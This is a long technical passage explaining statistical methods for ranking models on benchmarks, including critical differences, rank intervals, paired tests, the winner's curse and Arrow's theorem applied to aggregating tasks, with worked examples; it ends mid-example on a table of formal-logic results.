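Researchers who compare models on many datasets often show ties with bars instead of shared ranks. They use a critical-difference diagram, which Janez Demšar introduced in 2006. evaluma's *Frequentist Model Comparison* describes the procedure. The software ranks the models on each dataset and first runs a Friedman test, which checks for any difference among them at all. If there is one, the Nemenyi test compares every pair by average rank. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference (CD) apart:

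CD = *q* √(*k*(*k* + 1) / 6*N*)

Here *k* is the number of models, *N* is the number of datasets, and *q* is a constant that depends on *k* and the significance level. For four models at the 5% level, *q* is 2.57, so with 20 datasets the critical difference is 1.05.

Suppose A, B, C and D have average ranks of 1.5, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.9 over 20 datasets. A and B are 0.5 apart and B and C are 0.6 apart, so both pairs tie. A and C are 1.1 apart, so A beats C. D is at least 1.3 behind the others and loses to all of them.

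In the diagram, the models are placed along a line by average rank, and a bar spans each group without significant differences. One bar joins A and B, another joins B and C, and D has no bar. Two models tie only if a single bar covers both, so A and C don't tie, even though B is on both bars. Reading the linked bars as one group repeats the mistake in the fourth ranking rule.

The critical difference is the same for every pair, so the results form a semiorder and the bars can show all of them correctly. Bars can't always do this for tests that have a different threshold for each pair. If the models ranked first and third tied but the first beat the second, a bar joining the tied pair would also cover the second model and wrongly show it as tied with the first.

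### Would more data remove the problem?

A sceptic could argue that intransitive ties are only a symptom of short tests:

1. Each system has an exact long-run success rate on a given kind of task.
2. Any two exact rates are either equal or different, and equality chains.
3. With enough tasks, a test will detect any difference between two rates.
4. Intransitive ties will therefore disappear once the test is long enough.

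For ties caused by sampling error, this is correct. Suppose the long-run rates of A, B and C are exactly 81%, 78% and 75%, and that their scores match those rates at every test length:

| Tasks per system | Pairs that tie | Do the ties chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 365 | All three | Yes |
| About 365 to 1,390 | A and B, B and C | No |
| About 1,390 to 1,530 | B and C | Yes |
| More than about 1,530 | None | Yes |

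Ties also chain when the test is too short to separate any of the systems, so ties that chain are not a sign of a good test.

In practice, benchmarks often can't be made long enough to separate tied systems. In Huang's example, the top two entries on SWE-bench Verified differed by two tasks out of 500. If their scores exactly matched their long-run success rates, independent tests would need about 80,000 tasks per system for the gap to reach significance. New systems may also score between old ones, creating new ties.

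Two systems that tie on each of several benchmarks may not tie when the results are pooled, because pooling gives evaluators more data. Suppose A leads B by 3 points on each of four 500-task benchmarks, with the same scores each time. The systems tie on all four, but over the combined 2,000 tasks *z* is 2.35, so A beats B.

A similar difficulty arises in combining people's preferences. Alexandrie proved that two plausible principles conflict when individual indifference is intransitive. The first is that if society is indifferent to a change for one person and to a change for another, it should be indifferent to both changes together. The second is that when a change affects only one person, society should share that person's preference.

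Ties defined by a practical margin can fail to chain even when there is no sampling error, so more data can't solve the problem. Suppose a robotics team decides that gaps of less than 5 points don't matter, and it knows that the exact success rates of systems A, B and C are 81%, 78% and 75%. A and B are practically equivalent, and so are B and C, but A is better than C by 6 points, which is enough to matter.

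If a 6-point gap matters, a 3-point gap matters at least a little for the tasks themselves, since 3 points on 10,000 tasks is 300 more failures. But the margin for treating two systems as tied can come from the cost of switching. If switching costs a team as much as it would gain from 5 points, a team using C should switch to A but not to B, and a team using B should stay with B. These decisions are consistent, even though "not worth switching" holds from C to B and from B to A but not from C to A. A team that doesn't use any of the systems yet has no switching cost, so it should choose A if prices are equal.

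Small losses can also build up if a team always compares a new version with the one before it. Suppose the team accepts any update that scores within 2 points of the current version, and each update is 1 point worse than the last. Six updates would take the system from 81% to 75%, and every one would pass. The team can prevent this by comparing every update with the original version, in which case the third update, at 78%, would fail.

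## How certain a rank is

If A had solved 8 fewer of the 500 tasks and B 8 more, B would have come first with 398 to A's 397. Each score would have moved by only 1.6 points, less than one standard error. A rank stays the same while the scores change gradually, then jumps when two of them cross.

On a crowded leaderboard, a small change in score can move a system many places. If 20 systems were each 0.2 points from the next, a system near the top that solved 10 fewer tasks would drop about ten places. Where scores are far apart, a rank can be more certain than the score. D's 95% confidence interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%, but D would be fourth anywhere in that range because C's interval starts at 71.2%.

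A leaderboard can show the uncertainty in a system's rank with a rank interval, which is the range of ranks consistent with the data at a stated confidence level.

### Counting significant wins and losses

Someone who knew every system's long-run score could find a system's rank by counting either the better systems or the worse ones. With *M* systems and no ties:

rank = 1 + number of better systems = *M* − number of worse systems

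Nobody knows the long-run scores, so Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, count only the differences that a significance test supports:

- best rank = 1 + the number of systems that are significantly better
- worst rank = *M* − the number of systems that are significantly worse

In the earlier tests, A beat C and D, while B and C beat only D. That gives these intervals:

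| System | Significantly better systems | Significantly worse systems | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | C, D | 1 to 2 |
| B | None | D | 1 to 3 |
| C | A | D | 2 to 3 |
| D | A, B, C | None | 4 |

Arena's method gave A, B and C each a rank spread of 1 to 3. Confidence intervals for the gaps would work as well as tests. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses them to build rank intervals for a given prompt, so a model can have a narrow interval on one prompt and a wide one on another.

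### Correcting for many comparisons

The intervals in the table are too narrow. Every test can produce a false positive, and just one can be enough to exclude a system's true rank from its interval. Neuhof and Benjamini correct for this with Holm's procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *K* tests and an error rate of *α*, the smallest p-value must be no more than *α*/*K*, the next no more than *α*/(*K* − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit, and neither that result nor any later one counts as significant.

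The number of tests depends on the claim. A rank interval for one system needs three tests of whether each of the other three systems is better and three of whether each is worse. Each set of three tests gets half of the 5% error rate, so the thresholds in each set are 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025.

A's win over C, with a one-sided p-value of 0.011, narrows A's interval but not C's. In the tests for A's interval, the win over D has a smaller p-value and comes first, so the win over C only has to meet the second threshold, which it does. In the tests for C's interval, the loss to A has the smallest p-value, so it has to meet the first threshold, which it doesn't.

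A claim about all four ranks at once requires 12 one-sided tests. A's win over C has the fourth-smallest p-value, after the three wins over D, and it is above its threshold of 0.0056.

| System | No correction | Corrected for one system | Corrected for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |

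The middle correction gives at least 95% confidence only for a system that someone chose before seeing the results. A reader who looks up the winner's interval after seeing the ranking needs the last column, where there is at least a 95% chance that all four intervals are right.

Correction often visibly changes rank intervals on long lists. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) applied the one-system correction to Arena votes on 45 models. Their intervals matched Arena's rank spreads for about half of the models and were mostly wider for the rest.

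### Testing on the same tasks

These tests treated the four scores as independent, but all four systems attempted the same 500 tasks. A task that both A and B solve, or both fail, gives no reason to prefer either system. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, therefore uses only the tasks on which they disagree. If A alone solves *b* tasks and B alone solves *c*:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

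Suppose A solves 25 tasks that B fails, and B solves 10 that A fails. Then *z* is 15/√35, or about 2.5, instead of the 1.2 from the independent test. The p-value falls from 0.24 to 0.01, and the 95% confidence interval for A's lead narrows from [−2.0, 8.0] points to [0.7, 5.3]. If the other results stay the same, A's uncorrected rank interval shrinks to rank 1 only, and B's shrinks to ranks 2–3.

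The benefit depends on how much the two systems' successes overlap. In every row below, A solves 405 tasks and B solves 390:

| Only A solves | Only B solves | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 95 | 1.0 |
| 89 | 74 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 0 | 3.9 |

The second row is what we would expect if one system's success on a task were unrelated to the other's. In the first row, the systems tend to fail on different tasks, so the independent test slightly understates the noise.

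Pairing helps most when two systems are nearly identical. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with compressed versions of themselves. If both versions solve about half of the tasks and disagree on 10%, treating the scores as independent overstates the uncertainty of the gap by a factor of about 2.2. One compressed Llama model scored only 0.79 points lower than the original across several benchmarks, but the paired p-value was about 0.00002.

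Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks on which the two versions are likely to agree. Dropping the 465 tasks on which A and B agreed would leave *z* at 2.5 but increase A's lead from 3 points to 43. The shortened test can show which system is better, but the gap no longer measures how much they differ on ordinary work.

Averaging several attempts at each task can make a paired test more precise, because it removes much of the noise from models varying their answers. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

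### What counts as one observation

A paired test can still be overconfident if the tasks come in groups. Suppose the 500 tasks cover five subjects, with 100 tasks each:

| Subject | Only A solves | Only B solves | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 points |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 points |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 points |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 point |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −2 points |

The totals are still 25 and 10, so A's lead is significant if each task is one observation. If each subject is one observation, there are only five, with a mean difference of 3 and a standard error of 2.6, and the p-value is about 0.32. The first test supports the claim that A would do better on new tasks from these five subjects, but not that it would do better on tasks from a sixth subject.

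The same issue arises when a test contains several versions of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and its paraphrases as a single unit. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would reduce a *z* of 2.5 to between 1.0 and 1.5.

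Neuhof and Benjamini measured how much the choice of unit matters on MMLU. They had results for 15 models on 57 subjects, with 100 variants of the prompt, and sampled 100 questions per subject. That makes 570,000 answers per model. The average gap between two models was the same in every analysis, and only the estimate of its noise changed:

| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 570,000 | Every model has a single rank |
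| Prompt variant | 100 | Models are again clearly separated |
| Subject | 57 | Intervals overlap, and three models could each be fourth |

The models stayed separated when the researchers used only 57 prompt variants, so having fewer units does not fully explain the overlap. The order of the models varies more between subjects than between prompts. On clinical knowledge, the models fell into several distinct groups, while on virology almost all were indistinguishable. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three.

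The single ranks are valid for this set of answers, but they are of little use for predicting how the models would rank on a new subject. They also depend on very small gaps, which 570,000 answers are enough to detect. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore repeated the analysis, counting a model as better only if its lead was significantly larger than a practical margin of 2 points. The intervals then overlapped whichever unit they used.

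Neuhof and Benjamini's rule uses a margin more strictly than Huang's. A's lead over C is 6 points, which exceeds the margin by 4 points but by only 1.5 standard errors in the independent test. A, B and C would therefore all have a rank interval of 1 to 3 under Neuhof and Benjamini's rule, although A would still beat C under Huang's.

### Checking a leaderboard pair by pair

Huang treats a ranking as a set of claims that one system is better than another, and tests each claim in the following steps:

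1. State the estimand, which is the exact quantity that the score is meant to estimate. This includes the mix of tasks and the method of deciding whether an attempt succeeded. State the practical margin too.
2. Check that both systems have results for every group of tasks in that mix.
3. Recalculate both scores using the stated mix.
4. Resample the tasks to get a 95% interval for the gap.
5. If experts and an automatic method both marked the attempts, check whether they favour the same system.
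6. Calculate how far the mix of tasks would have to change before the lead disappeared.
7. Give the pair the first label in the table below that applies.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | A system has no results for part of the stated mix |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert and automatic marking favour different systems |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the gap is below the margin |
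| Target-sensitive | Changing to the stated mix reverses the winner or clearly moves the gap by more than the margin |
| Stable | None of these problems applies |

In the five-subject example, each subject has 20% of the weight. A's lead would disappear if 22.5% of the total weight moved from subjects 1 and 2 to subject 5. The label "underpowered" can be misleading, since a true gap of 1 point is below a 2-point margin no matter how long the test is.

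Huang tested the labeling procedure on simulated data with known answers. Across five scenarios, each run 300 times, it gave the correct label at least 95.7% of the time.

In Huang's comparison of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, 39 of the 45 pairs were unresolved, or "underpowered". Of the other six, five were stable and one was target-sensitive. Giving each repository equal weight put a different entry first. One of the two entries that had tied for the lead at 79.2% fell to 76.8%, while an entry with 78.8% fell only to 78.0%. But their intervals were each about 15 points wide and overlapped almost completely, so the change in order is not good evidence that the published order was wrong.

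Even the five stable pairs are weak evidence about the top ten as a whole. If all ten entries were equally good, 45 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average. Huang also calculated simultaneous intervals, which allow for all 45 comparisons, and all of these intervals included zero. A stable label is enough evidence for someone who picked that pair in advance, but it can't establish which of the ten entries is best.

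Other leaderboards gave clearer results. On DataAgentBench, which tests agents on questions about data, only 10 of 28 pairs were underpowered. All 66 comparisons among the top 12 systems on the Open Agent leaderboard were stable, although the public data contained only group totals, so Huang couldn't estimate uncertainty from individual tasks.

Some disagreements between rankings come from the scoring rather than the sample size. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 attempts by four AI agents at web tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts mark the attempts, but GPT-4o ranks first when GPT-4o-mini marks them. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the success rate by 7.9 points, and an automatic checker underestimated it by 8.6. Each reversed the experts' order for one of the six pairs of agents. A longer test with the same judge would measure its approval rate more precisely but would not correct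 its errors.

Cost can also change which agent is the better choice. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, Huang subtracted a cost penalty from each agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first until the penalty reached 5.14 percentage points per dollar, when o4-mini overtook it. So Claude was the better buy only if a successful conversation was worth more than about $19.50. That figure is uncertain because all six comparisons between the four systems were underpowered.

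How an agent is run can matter far more than either of these. On tau2-bench's telecom tasks, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four set-ups.

### The winner's curse

The system in first place is usually there through both ability and luck, so its score tends to be higher than it would be on new tasks. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

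Suppose several systems all have a long-run success rate of 78%, and each takes an independent test of 500 tasks. Any one system's score will average 78%, but the highest of three scores will average 79.6%. The highest of ten will average 80.9%, which is almost exactly A's score.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with success rates of 50% and 50.5%. On 500 tasks, the winning score averaged 51.5%, while the winners' true rate averaged 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. When the gap was 10 points, the better model nearly always won, and the average winning score almost matched the winners' average true rate.

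To estimate the bias on a real leaderboard, they use a method called the *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each one.
2. Rank the models on those tasks. Take the winner's score on them and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
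4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a small sample is noisier than the full benchmark.
5. Subtract the result from the published top score.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, and any lead the winner had by luck on the original tasks would carry over to every draw. Drawing fewer tasks adds enough noise to outweigh small leads of this kind. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, rank intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some systems were exactly tied, compared with 98% for intervals based on corrected tests.

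Xu and colleagues applied their method to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than 1 point on seven of them. Here are five examples:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted score | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
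| tau2-bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

A tier is a group of models whose rank intervals all share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders each had an interval of 1 to 6. These intervals cover only the middle 80% of a model's ranks across the draws. With 95% intervals, the top tier would grow from 13 models to 24.

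The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, but seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias of 0.9 points. In *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?*, Lin, Campos and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem on MS MARCO, an earlier leaderboard for document search, where the fifth record-holder was the first to beat the original one significantly on all three of their tests.

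Xu and colleagues checked their adjustment by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But it removes only the systematic part of the error. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The adjustment can also subtract too much when the winner is well ahead.

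The tiers are less robust than the adjustment. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between tasks from the same repository, the adjustment on SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 models to 4. The benchmark draws on only 12 repositories, so it is hard to know which top tier is more accurate.

A longer benchmark reduces the bias about as slowly as it reduces the standard error. Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the bias to a quarter of a point on SWE-bench Verified would take about 10,000 tasks. The leader is still the best guess, but buyers should expect it to do a little worse than its score suggests, which matters if it costs more.

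### Predicting a rank on a new task

A buyer with a new kind of task needs to know where a system is likely to rank on that task, which may differ from its average rank. Neuhof and Benjamini's hierarchical method first builds a rank interval for each existing task (a whole dataset or subject). It then combines those intervals into a prediction interval for the system's rank on a new task.

Suppose A's rank intervals on seven datasets are 1, 1, 1 to 2, 1 to 2, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. The method sorts the best ranks and the worst ranks separately, from low to high. With *N* datasets and an error rate of *α* for the second stage, the ends of the prediction interval are:

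- the best rank in position (*N* + 1)*α*/2, rounded down
- the worst rank in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*/2), rounded up

Neuhof and Benjamini set *α* at 0.5 for real leaderboards. A's prediction interval then runs from the second of the best ranks, which is 1, to the sixth of the worst ranks, which is 3.

The guarantee is fairly weak. With a 5% error rate in the first stage, the interval has at least a 45% chance of containing A's true rank on a new dataset, if that dataset comes from the same population as the old ones. In simulations with 200 results per model on each task and no ties or correlations between models, the actual chance was between 73% and 82%. A smaller *α* would give a stronger guarantee but a wider interval.

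More data on each dataset would make A's rank there more certain, but it wouldn't necessarily narrow the prediction interval. If A is truly first on some datasets and fourth on others, its rank on a new dataset will still be hard to predict.

The separate intervals can show why a prediction is uncertain. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 44 models on 51 datasets from TabArena, which compares methods for making predictions from tables of data. Two of the top models, RealMLP and CatBoost, had identical prediction intervals. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others. RealMLP's intervals were narrower on regression tasks, where the aim is to predict a number, which is a reason to prefer it for a new regression task.

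The prediction intervals also differed from TabArena's own ratings. One version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method, had a higher rating than five other models, but all versions of it consistently ranked at the bottom across the datasets. Neuhof and Benjamini still recommend publishing scores alongside rank intervals, to show how far apart the models are.

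## Combining results from several benchmarks

Suppose the organisers of the invented leaderboard add a law benchmark and a maths benchmark and want an overall ranking. They can average each system's three scores, or they can use only its rank on each benchmark.

| System | Original | Law | Maths | Mean score | Mean rank | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 64% | 70% | 71.7% | 1.33 | 89% |
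| B | 78% | 63% | 90% | 77.0% | 1.67 | 78% |
| C | 75% | 60% | 68% | 67.7% | 3.00 | 33% |
| D | 60% | 50% | 66% | 58.7% | 4.00 | 0% |

B has the highest mean score, but A comes first by mean win rate. A system's mean win rate is the share of its comparisons with the other listed systems that it wins, averaged over opponents and benchmarks. A beats all three other systems on the original and law benchmarks and two of them on the maths benchmark, so it wins eight of its nine comparisons.

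If there are no ties, mean rank and mean win rate always produce the same order. With *M* systems, the one ranked *r* on a benchmark beats *M* − *r* of its *M* − 1 rivals, so:

mean win rate = (*M* − mean rank) / (*M* − 1)

The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, also produces this order.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores across tasks and ordinal if it uses only the ranking on each task.

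### What each average depends on

B ranks first by mean score because its 20-point lead in maths outweighs A's leads of 3 points and 1 point elsewhere. If the organisers had marked maths out of 10 and averaged the raw numbers, B would have led maths by only 2 points, with 9 against A's 7, and A would have come first overall. Converting every score to a percentage removes the effect of different units, but it doesn't show that 20 points in maths are worth more than a total of 4 points elsewhere.

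Zhang and Hardt compare this with an old objection in economics to adding up different people's satisfaction. They also point out that averaging rewards progress more on tasks where scores are easier to raise. A buyer whose work is an even mix of the tasks can still use the mean, as with systems X and Y earlier.

A's first place by win rate depends on the scores of C and D. Suppose C and D each gain 5 points in maths, reaching 73% and 71%, while A's and B's scores stay the same on every benchmark. A then drops from second to fourth in maths and its mean win rate falls to 67%, so B takes the overall lead with an unchanged 78%.

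Adding a system doesn't change the other systems' mean scores, unless the organisers first rescale each benchmark so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. A new worst or best system would then change the other systems' results.

### HELM's change of rule

HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford University, has used both mean win rates and average scores. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) chose mean win rate for *HELM Lite* because its tests measured success differently. Some counted exact matches, some gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the translation test measured similarity to a reference translation. They considered an average of such scores easy to understand but dubious in meaning. They also acknowledged that readers can't interpret a mean win rate without knowing which models are on the list.

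*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) switched from mean win rate to mean score because mean win rate depends on the set of models and because small changes in scores can reverse ranks. The example of C and D shows both effects. A later HELM leaderboard for Arabic, from Stanford CRFM, also reports mean scores.

The switch brought back the problem of comparing points from different tests. Four of the five tests in HELM Capabilities report a percentage, but on the fifth, WildBench, LLM judges rate conversations from 1 to 10. The organisers rescale those ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. Raising a model's average WildBench rating by one point therefore adds as much to its overall mean as about 50 more correct answers on GPQA, a test with 448 graduate-level questions, although nothing in the two tests makes those improvements equally valuable.

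Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of its high score on a competition mathematics test. Other models led on the remaining four tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on two of them and came second overall with 0.674, so a slightly different weighting could have reversed the top two.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Their version has four conditions:

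1. **Non-dictatorship.** No single task determines the overall order of every pair of models regardless of the other tasks.
2. **Pareto efficiency.** If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two, so it doesn't depend on which other models are on the list.
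4. **Universality.** The rule works for at least three tasks, for any list of three or more models, and for every possible combination of task rankings.

No rule that turns task rankings into an overall ranking can satisfy all four conditions. Mean win rate breaks the third and satisfies the others. For example, it satisfies Pareto efficiency because a model that beats another on every task also beats every model that the other one beats.

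The proof shows that the last three conditions together produce a dictator. A group of tasks is decisive if, whenever its tasks all put one model above another, the overall ranking does too.

1. By Pareto efficiency, all the tasks together are decisive.
2. Split any decisive group of two or more tasks into two parts. By universality, the first part could rank three models *x*, *y*, *z*, the second part *z*, *x*, *y*, and any tasks outside the group *y*, *z*, *x*.
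3. Both parts put *x* above *y*, so *x* is above *y* overall. Wherever *z* goes, it must be below *x* or above *y*.
4. If *z* is below *x*, the overall ranking agrees with the first part against every other task. If *z* is above *y*, it agrees with the second part against every other task.
5. Independence and Pareto efficiency extend this result from one pair of models to all pairs, so one of the two parts is decisive by itself.
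6. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive task, which is a dictator.

The theorem doesn't apply to mean scores, because they use more than the order of the models on each task.

### Nine tasks and a fourth model

Zhang and Hardt show how mean win rate breaks independence with an example that uses the same three orderings as the proof:

| Number of tasks | Order of models 1, 2 and 3 | Order after adding model 4 |
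|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 start level, but adding model 4 puts model 2 ahead:

| Model | Wins among three models | Wins among four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 18 | 16 of 27 |
| 2 | 10 of 18 | 19 of 27 |
| 3 | 7 of 18 | 9 of 27 |
| 4 | – | 10 of 27 |

Models 1, 2 and 3 keep the same order on every task. Model 2 pulls ahead because it beats model 4 on all nine tasks, while model 1 beats model 4 on only six. The developer of model 2 could therefore gain from submitting model 4, even though it is worse than model 2 on every task.

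Zhang and Hardt count each model as one of its own opponents, so their fractions have larger denominators, but the order is the same. They print 17/36 as model 1's new win rate, but the correct value is 16/36. The error doesn't affect the conclusion because model 2 has 19/36.

### Majority cycles

Organisers could instead compare models two at a time and rank the one that wins on more tasks higher. This rule, pairwise majority, satisfies independence because the result for each pair depends only on how those two models compare on each task. But it gives no ranking in the nine-task example, because model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

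A majority cycle differs from the intransitive ties on the original benchmark. There, A tied with B and B tied with C, even though A beat C. Sorting by score still gave a consistent order. In a cycle, the wins themselves are intransitive, so no set of scores could reproduce them.

A longer test eventually removes ties caused by sampling error, but it can make a cycle more certain. With 900 tasks in the same proportions as the original nine, the closest of the three majorities would be 500 to 400, which is statistically significant (*z* = 3.3).

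### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

If every task ranked the models in the same order, none of these problems would arise, but one task would be enough. Zhang and Hardt therefore studied seven cardinal benchmarks and eleven ordinal ones to see whether benchmarks with more varied tasks have less stable rankings.

Their diversity measure is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Their sensitivity measure is how much the overall ranking can change after a change that preserves the models' order on each task. They report it both as the share of pairs of models that switch order and as the largest move by any model, relative to the largest possible move.

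For cardinal benchmarks, the change replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models but, on average, keeps their order. If the organisers of the invented leaderboard did this to 85% of the maths questions, B's lead over A in maths would shrink from 20 points to about 3, and A would have the higher mean score.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of such changes that would disturb each ranking most. Here are three of the results:

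| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of fairly similar language tasks, while OpenLLM mixes mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning. Across the cardinal benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and 0.77 with the largest move. The plots also include artificial benchmarks, such as one task copied 100 times and a set of random scores. If the correlations include these extremes, they probably overstate how strongly diversity is related to the two measures in real benchmarks.

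Whether these changes are irrelevant is debatable. The search could randomise 99% or more of a task's answers, which removes nearly all of that task's weight in the mean. Organisers who chose the weights for a reason would expect the ranking to change. When the search had to leave at least half of each task's answers intact, the figures for OpenLLM fell to 13% of pairs and a largest move of 45%.

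For ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and looked for lower-ranked models whose addition would change the order of that top fifth. The correlations with diversity were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of the benchmarks, adding lower-ranked models could move at least one top model by half of the maximum distance or more. But seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models each, so their top fifth is about five models and half of the maximum distance is only two places.

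How much results conflict in real benchmarks depends on whether we compare whole benchmarks or individual tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports results for 16 systems on a large collection of agent benchmarks. A single underlying dimension accounts for 67.1% of the variation in scores across benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Combining rankings from whole benchmarks should therefore involve less conflict than combining rankings from individual tasks.

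Organisers also have to decide which tests to include. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues) studies how to choose a small set of tests that represents a larger one. One of its conditions is that the share of tests placing a model in the top *r* must be nearly the same in both sets, for every model and every *r*. A model's mean win rate is the average of those shares over every *r* below the number of models. If no share differs by more than 2 percentage points between the two sets, no mean win rate does either, but two models less than 4 points apart could still swap places.

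### Tests based on mean ranks

The Nemenyi test, which produces the bars in critical-difference diagrams, compares mean ranks. Its result for two methods therefore depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, recommend that researchers stop using tests based on mean ranks.

They describe how a researcher could make a new method look better by adding weaker versions of it. Suppose a new method and an existing one each win on 10 of 20 datasets. Compared alone, they both have a mean rank of 1.5. Now the researcher adds three weaker variants that always finish directly behind the new method:

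| Datasets | Existing method | New method | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 where the existing method wins | 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 10 where the new method wins | 5 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Mean rank | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 |

With five methods and 20 datasets, a difference in mean rank of about 1.4 is significant, even after correcting for testing every pair. The new method is now "significantly better" than the existing one, although each still wins on half of the datasets.

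Adding methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two algorithms with clearly different performance on 20 datasets. The sign test, which counts only how often each one wins, detected the difference 94% of the time. After they added three much stronger algorithms, the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time. The gap between the two mean ranks stayed the same, but the gap required for significance became √5 (about 2.2) times as large.

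The problem also appears in real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets, including naive Bayes and a variant called hidden naive Bayes. They ran the test on each of the ten groups of four classifiers that contained both. The difference between the two was significant in seven groups and not in the other three.

They recommend testing each pair separately with the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and correcting for the number of pairs. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the two versions of naive Bayes, regardless of which other classifiers are included. It is usually more powerful than the sign test, but it assumes that the differences between two methods are distributed symmetrically. Pairwise tests don't guarantee a ranking, though, because the sign test would find a significant cycle in the 900-task version of Zhang and Hardt's example.

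### When majority voting gives a ranking

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only some of them. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns that guarantee a consistent ranking under pairwise majority. The voters in this analysis are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, on a single dataset.

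They first show that cycles do occur. These are HELM's results for three models on formal logic, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

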